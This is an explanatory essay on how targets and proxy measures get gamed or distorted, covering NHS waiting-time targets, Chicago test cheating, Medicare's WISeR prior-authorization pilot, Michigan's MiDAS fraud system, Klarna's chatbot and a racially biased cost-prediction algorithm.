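The English National Health Service (NHS) offers some of the best evidence on what organisations do under pressure to hit targets. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets, with most attention on a few key ones. Managers whose organisations scored badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production planning.

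Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Once the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

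Some of the ambulance improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If crews record their arrivals honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer, with some random variation. In these services it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine. Emergency departments had a smaller peak at the four-hour limit, which is more ambiguous because staff who hurry to treat patients before the deadline also produce one.

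Services could also exploit the definitions. The share of emergency calls that ambulance services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and services disagreed about when to start the clock. When hospitals had to find a bed within 12 hours for patients they were admitting, some moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds. Others left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls.

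Official figures also differed from patients' accounts. In 2004–05 hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were seen in that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap is only a rough upper estimate of the misreporting.

In later years, ambulance services gamed the target in ways that did not require falsifying times. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes services that sent more than one vehicle to the same call to be sure of meeting the eight-minute target. As a result, one in four vehicles was stood down before it arrived. No target covered patients who were not in immediate need, and some waited several hours.

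In the most serious case that Bevan and Hood report, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. Staff had shifted attention from unmeasured to measured work, as the multitask model predicts. No figures were falsified, so an auditor who checked only whether new patients had been seen on time would have found nothing wrong.

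Bevan and Hood sort managers and professionals by motive. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" do their best without fiddling the data. "Reactive gamers" share the broad aims of the system but game it when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they do. Reactive gamers matter most here because their number can grow. An honest manager who sees a rival rewarded for false figures learns that honest reporting is a disadvantage, and may start gaming too.

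Targets based on past results create another motive, known as the ratchet effect. Managers have a reason to exceed this year's target only slightly, because they can expect a harder one next year if they far exceed it. Soviet factory directors were known for this, and researchers found the same effect in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

In the studies Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. The range comes from scattered investigations of different targets, because nobody audited the data systematically. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole" and suggest that a suspicious observer might think it was deliberate, since ministers benefited from the reported success. Without an audit, officials could not tell whether a good figure resulted from good care, neglect of unmeasured work or manipulated data.

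### Teachers who changed test answers

Data from Chicago's schools give a much better estimate of how often people cheat. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading on a multiple-choice test taken each May. Schools on probation could be closed and their staff dismissed. From 1997 the city also held back pupils in certain grades whose scores were too low. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

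Jacob and Levitt had every pupil's answer to every question for 1993 to 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in scores that vanished the next year, since pupils do not retain knowledge they never had. They ranked each class's average gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

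In an invented example, a class with average gains in both years (0.5 and 0.5) scores 0.5. A class with excellent gains followed by average ones (0.95 and 0.5) scores about 1.15. A class with excellent gains followed by terrible ones (0.95 and 0.1) scores about 1.71, which makes it the most suspicious of the three.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change the answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. The researchers searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their scores in other years. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched overall, whether the matches were concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

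An honest classroom can show either suspicious answers or erratic scores. Across most classes the two were only weakly related, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with erratic scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship from the middle of the range to the top and counted the excess as cheating. In an invented example, the trend predicts erratic scores in 7 of the 100 most suspicious classes, but 25 have them. Jacob and Levitt would then estimate that 18 of those classes cheated, without knowing for certain which 18. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that cheating on at least one of four tests affected between 3.4% and 5.6% of classrooms.

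The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers altered real answer sheets to imitate clumsy cheating, changing six answers for half the class, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught only 4%. When a good teacher produced gains as large as those from the six-answer cheating, the method wrongly flagged the teacher 2% of the time.

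The strongest check came in 2002, when the school system retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives reading gains since the previous spring, in the test's standard units. All Chicago classrooms gained an average of 14.3 on the official test.

| Type of classroom | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
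| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In classrooms with both suspicious answers and unusually large gains, more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Pupils in classrooms with suspicious answers but ordinary gains had learned about half as much as the average class, which is consistent with weak teachers cheating to hide poor results. A school system that used only the official scores would have ranked the teachers who had probably cheated above those whose pupils had really learned.

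Cheating increased in response to incentives even though the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years. In classes one standard deviation below average, the two reforms raised the rate of cheating on a given test by about 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 1.1%. There was no significant change in above-average classes, where neither reform posed much of a threat. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was also more common in classes where a larger share of pupils' scores counted towards official results.

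### What the targets achieved

Evidence of gaming does not settle whether a target did more harm than good, but for hospital waiting lists, comparing England with Scotland helps to answer that question. The two countries had a common health policy until 1999. England then set maximum waits for non-emergency hospital treatment, starting at 18 months in March 2001 and falling in steps to six months by the end of 2005, with managers' jobs at risk. Scotland kept a looser 12-month guarantee for most of this period and did not publish hospitals' results.

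Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, subtracted the change in Scottish waiting times from the change in English ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both countries equally. By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. Much of both effects comes from Scottish waits growing longer, so the result relies on the assumption that English waits would likely have grown too without the targets. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar course to Scotland's, which supports that assumption.

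Misreporting is less of a worry here than with ambulance times, because these waits come from the records of patients whom hospitals treated. The official waiting-list figures are weaker evidence, but Propper, Sutton and colleagues found in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) that England had a smaller share of long waits relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data.

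English hospitals also did more work. Relative to Scotland, non-emergency admissions rose by 11%, while emergency admissions did not fall and patients' length of stay did not change. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average of 1.7%. For heart-attack patients the fall was 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8%. The death rate for emergency patients as a whole did not change significantly. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer, a small increase compared with the gains for patients with the longest waits.

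There was some manipulation of waiting lists. Hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, and time spent suspended did not count towards the target. They could also remove patients from the list. Propper and colleagues compared hospitals by how many of their patients were about to exceed the limit. Each quarter, a hospital near the top of that range admitted about 400 more patients than one near the bottom, removed about 180 more from the list and suspended about 70 more. Some of the removals and suspensions may have been sensible tidying of old lists.

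Propper and colleagues are careful about what their quality measures can detect. Death rates cover patients whom hospitals treated, and some of the people removed from the lists may never have received hospital care. Death rates would also have missed the harm to the 25 eye patients, who went blind. The policy also came with extra money. The findings held when the researchers allowed for spending, but reorganising a hospital is easier when its budget is growing.

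The four-hour emergency target has a similar record. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an economics paper, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, which estimated that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. The target also distorted some medical decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them for costly inpatient care. Yet mortality fell by 14%. A target can therefore change medical decisions in unintended ways and still leave patients better off on average.

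### Muller's charge of metric fixation

The historian Jerry Muller argues in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) that modern organisations suffer from "metric fixation". By this he means holding on to three beliefs despite bad results: that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience, that publishing the numbers makes an organisation accountable, and that the best way to motivate staff is to reward and punish them according to those numbers. He thinks measurement works best when professionals use it to examine their own work, with little money or reputation at stake.

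Much of the evidence supports him. In Chicago, raising the stakes increased cheating among the teachers with the most to lose. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's published star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. The government also failed to audit the figures, which fits his account of officials who would rather not learn how a target is working.

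The low-stakes alternative has a much worse record. Scotland set expectations without publishing hospitals' results or threatening managers, and its patients waited longer, as did patients in Wales. According to a London School of Economics account of Bevan's later research, by 2002 waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, although funding and goals were broadly similar. By LSE's summary, he concluded that strong incentives bring both better reported performance and attempts to game the system. The emergency department target probably saved lives overall, although it also led to dangerous queues of ambulances outside, which Muller uses as an example of a target that backfired.

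The results differed partly because some measures were closer to their goals than others. A shorter wait helps a patient in pain even if nothing else improves, so a hospital that really shortens waits has achieved part of the goal. A test score is only evidence of learning, so altering an answer sheet does nothing for the child. The cheating does not show that Chicago's reforms failed overall. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that such policies can raise achievement, and they think basic test security could prevent most of the cheating they found. None of these studies tests Muller's claim about judgement, because none compared decisions based on numbers with decisions experienced people made without them.

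### Ranking staff by their use of AI

In 2026 several technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process, and companies generally pay for them by volume. Companies normally try to keep computing costs down, but in these rankings high consumption counted as a sign of productive work. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that a leaderboard at Meta awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

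*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon told its staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers were watching anyway. Some reportedly ran trivial tasks to climb the ranking, even though there was no formal reward for doing so. Heavy use can still be worth the money. Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. That is one executive's impression of one engineer, and it doesn't show that increasing other people's usage would have the same effect.

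Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon scrapped the tracking after employees gave AI useless tasks, though Meta had earlier said that the employee who built its leaderboard chose to take it down. An Amazon senior vice-president reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that in October Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers to warn that using more AI does not necessarily lead to better work. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reported that the company still gives weight to its AI metrics despite accepting that they have flaws.

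## What happens when algorithmic decisions are run for savings or speed?

Managers in English hospitals and teachers in Chicago distorted their numbers without software. Since January 2026, the US government has been testing a system that combines software with direct payment for the measured result. Medicare, its health insurance for older and disabled people, uses six technology firms to review doctors' requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. It pays the firms a share of the money it saves. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

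The goal is to stop treatment that doesn't help patients while still paying for treatment they need. The measure is averted spending, which rises by the same amount whether a firm refuses a useless injection or a useful one. How much this distorts decisions depends on what a firm could lose by wrongly refusing treatment.

### Medicare's case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a financial reason to provide too many. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, put waste at about a quarter of all US health spending. It also cited an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Overtreatment and fraud can also hurt patients. One study that CMS cites linked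 as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse.

CMS chose prior authorization as its remedy, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional Medicare had required it for only a short list of services. The list included several outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. Medicare spending on these procedures fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, but that comparison has no control group, and the pandemic came between the two dates. More reassuringly, an evaluation of prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths, although Medicare had refused some patients' trips.

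These precedents support prior authorization, but they don't test the new way of paying for it. Hanson writes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they earn nothing extra from a refusal.

### How a refusal becomes a payment

A doctor in a pilot state can request approval before treating a patient. A doctor who treats first must wait while the firm reviews the claim, and Medicare pays only if the claim passes. Medicare's rules on what it covers stay the same either way. For a refusal before treatment, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

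payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in the state for visits that included the service, usually over the previous 12 months. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill. CMS uses an average because nobody can know what the doctor would have billed for a treatment that didn't happen.

The discount removes savings that Medicare would probably have made anyway. Medicare's regional contractors already rejected some claims as medically unnecessary, and CMS sets the discount equal to their 2025 rate of such rejections for each service and state. The payment rate is 25% for every service and state.

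The quality multiplier depends on the share of available quality points a firm earns in a quarter. A firm that earns at least 85% of the points keeps its full payment. A firm that earns between 60% and 84% keeps 95% of its payment, and one that earns less than 60% keeps 90%. The table applies these real rates to invented figures, a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 8%.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
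| Regional benchmark | $1,000 |
| After the 8% discount | $920 |
| A quarter of that, with a high quality score | $230 |
| With a middling quality score | $218.50 |
| With a low quality score | $207 |

The firm earns nothing when it approves a request. It also earns nothing when a doctor decides not to request a treatment because the paperwork is too much trouble, even though Medicare saves money. The formula doesn't deduct the cost of whatever the patient has instead, so if Medicare refuses an injection and then pays for months of physiotherapy, the firm is paid the same as if the patient had no other treatment. For claims that the firm reviews after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount it would have paid on the actual claim, then applies the same discount, rate and multiplier.

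### The built-in protections

CMS lists its safeguards in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage rules.
- CMS audits the firms' decisions, and the results feed into their quality scores.
- A firm can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor asks again, and it bears the cost of every extra review.
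- A firm receives no payment for a refusal that someone overturns on appeal, and must return the money if CMS has already paid.

Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the firm. If a doctor resubmits a request within 120 days of the first decision and the firm then approves it, the firm loses its payment for the refusal. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove a firm from the pilot.

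Details in the guide weaken some of these protections. The limit of one payment, for example, seems to last only 120 days. After that, CMS treats another request for the same patient and service as new for payment purposes, so a firm that refuses again could be paid a second time. If the firm approves the later request instead, it apparently keeps what it earned by refusing the first one.

Appealing is also harder than it appears from the list. A doctor can't appeal against a refused request directly, but has to provide the treatment, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and appeal against the denial. If the doctor won't take that financial risk, the patient gets no appeal. Firms can also refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents. If the doctor then gives up, the firm can be paid for the refusal even if the patient needed the treatment.

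A plan to exempt reliable providers creates another bad incentive. Providers who submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved can skip the reviews. The firm earns nothing from exempt providers, so if it has refused one of a provider's ten requests, it has a reason to refuse a second and keep the provider under review. However, an exemption would save the firm the cost of reviewing the requests.

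### Does losing the payment deter wrongful refusals?

According to a Q&A about the pilot on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, firms "will be financially penalized for inappropriate denials." Returning a payment is a weak penalty, because the firm loses only what it gained from the denials that someone managed to overturn.

Suppose a firm wrongly refuses a $230 payment, and the refusal has a 10% chance of being overturned (both figures are invented). On average, the firm keeps 90% of the payment, or $207, compared with nothing if it approves the request. Overturning wrongful refusals would make them unprofitable only if CMS added a fine.

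Let P be the payment, q the chance that someone overturns the refusal, and F a fine charged on top of the lost payment. The average return from a wrongful refusal is

(1 − q) × P − q × F

which falls to zero when F = P × (1 − q) / q. With q at 10%, the fine must be nine times the payment, or $2,070, just to cancel the gain. Anything above that makes the refusal a losing bet.

| Chance of being overturned | Share of payment kept on average | Fine that cancels the gain |
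|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 19 times the payment |
| 10% | 90% | 9 times the payment |
| 25% | 75% | 3 times the payment |
| 50% | 50% | Equal to the payment |

The payment rules contain no such fine, but they do include the quality multiplier, which is stronger than it looks because it applies to all of a firm's payments for the quarter. Suppose a firm makes 4,000 justified refusals in a quarter and is paid $230 for each, or $920,000 in total. It also makes 1,000 wrongful ones, and doctors and patients get 100 of them overturned.

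| Quality score after the wrongful refusals | Total payment | Gain from the wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| High (no reduction) | $1,127,000 | $207,000 |
| Middling (5% reduction) | $1,070,650 | $150,650 |
| Low (10% reduction) | $1,014,300 | $94,300 |

Even with the lowest score, the firm comes out ahead. If it had made only 300 wrongful refusals and still fallen to the lowest band, it would have lost about $36,000. It would have broken even at about 494 refusals. The multiplier can therefore deter a modest number of wrongful refusals if audits catch them, but it is a weaker deterrent to a firm that makes many. Once a firm is in the lowest band, each further wrongful refusal still brings in $186 on average, because its score can't drop to a lower band.

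Resubmissions could matter more. Suppose each clinical review costs the firm $50, and it could have approved the request without one. If doctors resubmit half of the wrongful refusals and the firm approves 80% of those, 40% of the refusals are overturned. The average payment to the firm per wrongful refusal falls to $138, reviews cost $75, and the firm clears $63. If doctors resubmit 90%, the average payment falls to about $64, reviews cost $95, and the firm loses about $31. CMS is thus right that its rules can reward getting the decision right the first time, but only when doctors resubmit often enough. Resubmitting takes staff time, and it depends on doctors receiving a letter that explains what was wrong with the request.

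Removal from the pilot is potentially the biggest penalty. If the rest of the contract would earn the firm $10 million in profit, a gain of $207,000 isn't worth it if it raises the chance of removal by more than about two percentage points. The strength of this deterrent depends on how well CMS's audits detect wrongful refusals.

These calculations assume a firm that considers only money, but its clinicians have professional duties and may refuse to cooperate. The calculations also leave out unintended mistakes, which the same incentives could make a firm slow to correct.

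### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot* (Muoio, 2026) described a programme with delayed approvals, poor communication and frustrated providers. A further batch of documents in October included warning letters that CMS had sent to four of the six firms between January and March.

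CMS expects firms to answer requests within three days, but its regional contractors reported that firms missed that limit for a significant number of requests, and one request waited 83 days. Hanson reported that on February 6 CMS told Genzeon, the firm for New Jersey, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the firm had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments.

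Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others and was meeting deadlines by the end of February. It said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The release contained no written replies from Innovaccer or from Virtix Health, the firm for Washington. Innovaccer later listed its improvements in slides for Ohio hospitals, including the portal, a call centre and clinical criteria revised after feedback from providers.

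The refusals are harder to interpret. Two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules. This would be expected if the payment formula were encouraging wrongful refusals. But there would also be many refusals if doctors were still learning what documents to send, or if CMS had chosen services that doctors often provide without good reason. An independent clinician would have to review a sample of the cases to distinguish between these explanations.

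The evidence of harm to patients comes mostly from the people who treat them. In a feedback survey about Innovaccer, one respondent described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited to hear about a procedure for spinal fractures. Others wrote that they had to cancel surgery. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also reported complaints from doctors and patients, some of whom called the trial "horrendous". Federal officials defended prior authorization in the same article, saying it can reduce fraud and contain costs. In April, hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Sixteen hospitals answered, and hospitals lose income when Medicare delays or refuses treatment.

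These accounts make it very likely that some patients spent longer in pain. They do not show how many, or how often a firm refused treatment that a patient needed and was entitled to. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish this either.

### Bad incentives or a bad start?

Many of the early failures look like the result of a rushed launch. CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned the agency that its software would be incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and told CMS that this was its only option. A firm that approves everything earns nothing under the formula, so this problem pushed decisions toward approval, against the financial incentive.

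A firm doesn't earn anything directly from unsent letters or a late portal either. It might gain indirectly if doctors who get no explanation give up and the refusals stand. A firm that pays for its own reviews also has a reason to hire too few people. But confusion and lack of time are enough to explain what happened in January and February, and several of the firms' problems eased after that.

If poor implementation alone were to blame, the share of refusals that are wrong should fall as the firms gain experience, but if the payment were distorting decisions, that share could stay high even after letters went out on time. A better test would compare the firms with contractors who are paid only their costs, looking at the same services and having outside clinicians re-read a sample of cases from each group. Comparing raw refusal rates would not be enough, because the better reviewer might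 refuse more.

Very little is known about what the AI contributes. Innovaccer describes tuning its system to find specific information in patients' charts, which is a different task from deciding who gets treated. Clinicians must confirm refusals, but EFF cites research suggesting that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. So far, the pilot provides better evidence about how a government pays for decisions than about the quality of an algorithm.

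In May 2026, GAO concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the firms, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect. GAO also noted that CMS calculates the firms' pay from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. GAO's conclusion was a legal one, not a finding that the firms used their authority badly.

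### Fewer treatments, of unknown value

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used a national database of electronic health records to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted treatments each month. They compared the six pilot states with all other states and the District of Columbia, from two years before the launch to six months after it.

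The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted treatments by about 20%. This comparison uses the difference-in-differences method, as did the one between English and Scottish waiting times.

Something else, such as a shortage of specialists, might have reduced treatment in those six states at the same time. The researchers therefore looked at services that CMS had planned to include in the pilot but never did. Use of these services did not change significantly, which makes it much more likely that the new requirement caused the fall.

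The effect also faded, quickly for the injections and only slightly for the rest.

| Fall in use relative to other states | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | 21% | 9% |
| Other targeted treatments | 21% | 18% |

The researchers suggest that the firms and doctors' offices may have sorted out early problems, or that doctors learned how to meet the requirements, or both. Postponed treatment could also have contributed. An injection postponed from March to May lowers the first quarter's count and raises the second's, so the 15% figure for the full six months is a better measure of missed injections than either quarter's figure. Even the 15% may include some injections that patients received in July.

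Neprash said the key unanswered question was whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Health records show that a patient had no injection, but the study did not assess whether each patient would have benefited from one. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett suggested that doctors were adapting rapidly, and that the extra work might lead to "relatively little change in who gets care". If so, Medicare would save little and few patients would go without care, contrary to both sides' strongest claims, but doctors would still have the extra paperwork.

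The study also measures total use, whereas the firms' pay depends on the requests they refuse. Total use falls with each refusal, but it also falls when a doctor decides that asking isn't worth the trouble, and the firm earns nothing from that saving. A programme could therefore reduce spending substantially while paying its reviewers little, or pay them a good deal for refusing treatments that patients then received after a late resubmission. To find out whether the pilot is worth its cost, CMS would need to know what happened to patients, what the extra administration cost their doctors, and how much it paid out.

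### Where the pilot stands

Critics in Congress have tried to end the pilot, so far without success. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for it. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, saw this as another sign of lawmakers' concern, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot, with the parties on opposite sides (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

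The stopgap spending law that has kept the programme running expires on December 11, 2026, and the next spending bill could include another attempt to stop the programme. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. CMS has said that it may add more firms, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possibilities. For some of these services, a delay of a few weeks could harm patients far more than a similar delay for a back injection.

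### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The effects are clearer in a much older case from Michigan, where the Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing or unsatisfactory answer as grounds for a finding of fraud. For nearly two years, the system issued many of these findings without any staff reading the case.

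The system caused some of the mismatches itself, because it could spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. In a hypothetical example, someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The system averages the earnings to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked throughout and lied about it. Many questionnaires also went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and the agency then treated their failure to respond as evidence against them.

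The state charged penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, did not involve fraud. In a wider count of 40,195 automated findings, 85% were wrong. Among another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong.

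The 93% often quoted as the system's error rate covers only cases in which the system had already found fraud. The share of all unemployment claims that the system got wrong must have been far lower, and the figure does not measure how much real fraud it missed. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between 85% and 44% does not measure the benefit of having a person involved. Human involvement did not guarantee a sound decision, since nearly half of the accusations made with it were still false.

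The harm in this case is proven. The agency reversed the findings and refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement with people it had falsely accused. The cause is also easier to identify than in the Medicare pilot. Penalties brought the state money, and automation let it process cases with fewer staff, so officials had reasons to welcome more fraud findings. But the system could have produced most of these errors even if nobody had stood to gain, because it treated an average as a weekly record and silence as guilt. The incentives better explain why the faults lasted so long, since the number of findings and the money they raised looked like success until someone reviewed the cases.

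### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had a milder version of the same trouble with a chatbot. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year.

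As well as speed and cost measures, Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Yet in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when organising the work, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

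The early satisfaction figures can be consistent with Klarna's later regret. An average score gives a conversation about a payment date the same weight as one about a thief using the customer's account. If most conversations are about simple questions like payment dates, a high average can hide bad service for customers with serious problems like theft. Klarna did not publish a breakdown that would show whether this happened, so it is only a possible explanation.

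Klarna kept its AI assistant but gave up the idea that customers with difficult problems could do without people. In November 2025 it reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved the company $60 million. Accounts that treat the episode as proof that AI customer service failed therefore go too far. Almost all of the evidence, favourable and unfavourable, comes from Klarna, and nobody outside the company has shown how much customers suffered.

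Klarna also risked losing customers, a reason to change course that is weaker in the two public programmes. A shopper who gets poor service can pay some other way next time. A Medicare patient in Ohio can't choose a different firm to review the request, and an unemployed worker in Michigan couldn't take a claim to another state agency.

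## How does machine learning produce the same failure?

Michigan's false accusations came largely from crude, hand-written rules about averages and missing answers. In machine learning, developers instead choose examples and a number to optimise, and a training procedure adjusts the program in many small steps to improve that number. Training therefore applies optimisation pressure automatically, whether or not the number represents the goal well. Developers can also introduce a poor proxy after training, when they reduce the computation a finished model needs and check only its average accuracy.

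### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

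The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. Cost was a reasonable thing to predict in some ways, because insurers already record it, sicker people usually cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money.

Black and White patients with similar risk scores had similar costs. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the software's predictions with actual costs would therefore have found little wrong. The software also didn't use race as an input.

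Black patients were sicker, however, than White patients with the same risk score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of risk, above which the hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Equal costs hid this difference because spending depends on the care people receive as well as the care they need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A more accurate cost prediction would not have solved the problem, because the lower spending was real.

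To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better software would not necessarily produce the second figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software would have to predict, and never brought in sicker White patients from below the cutoff.

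Obermeyer and colleagues got a more practical estimate by training new programs that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second program was less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

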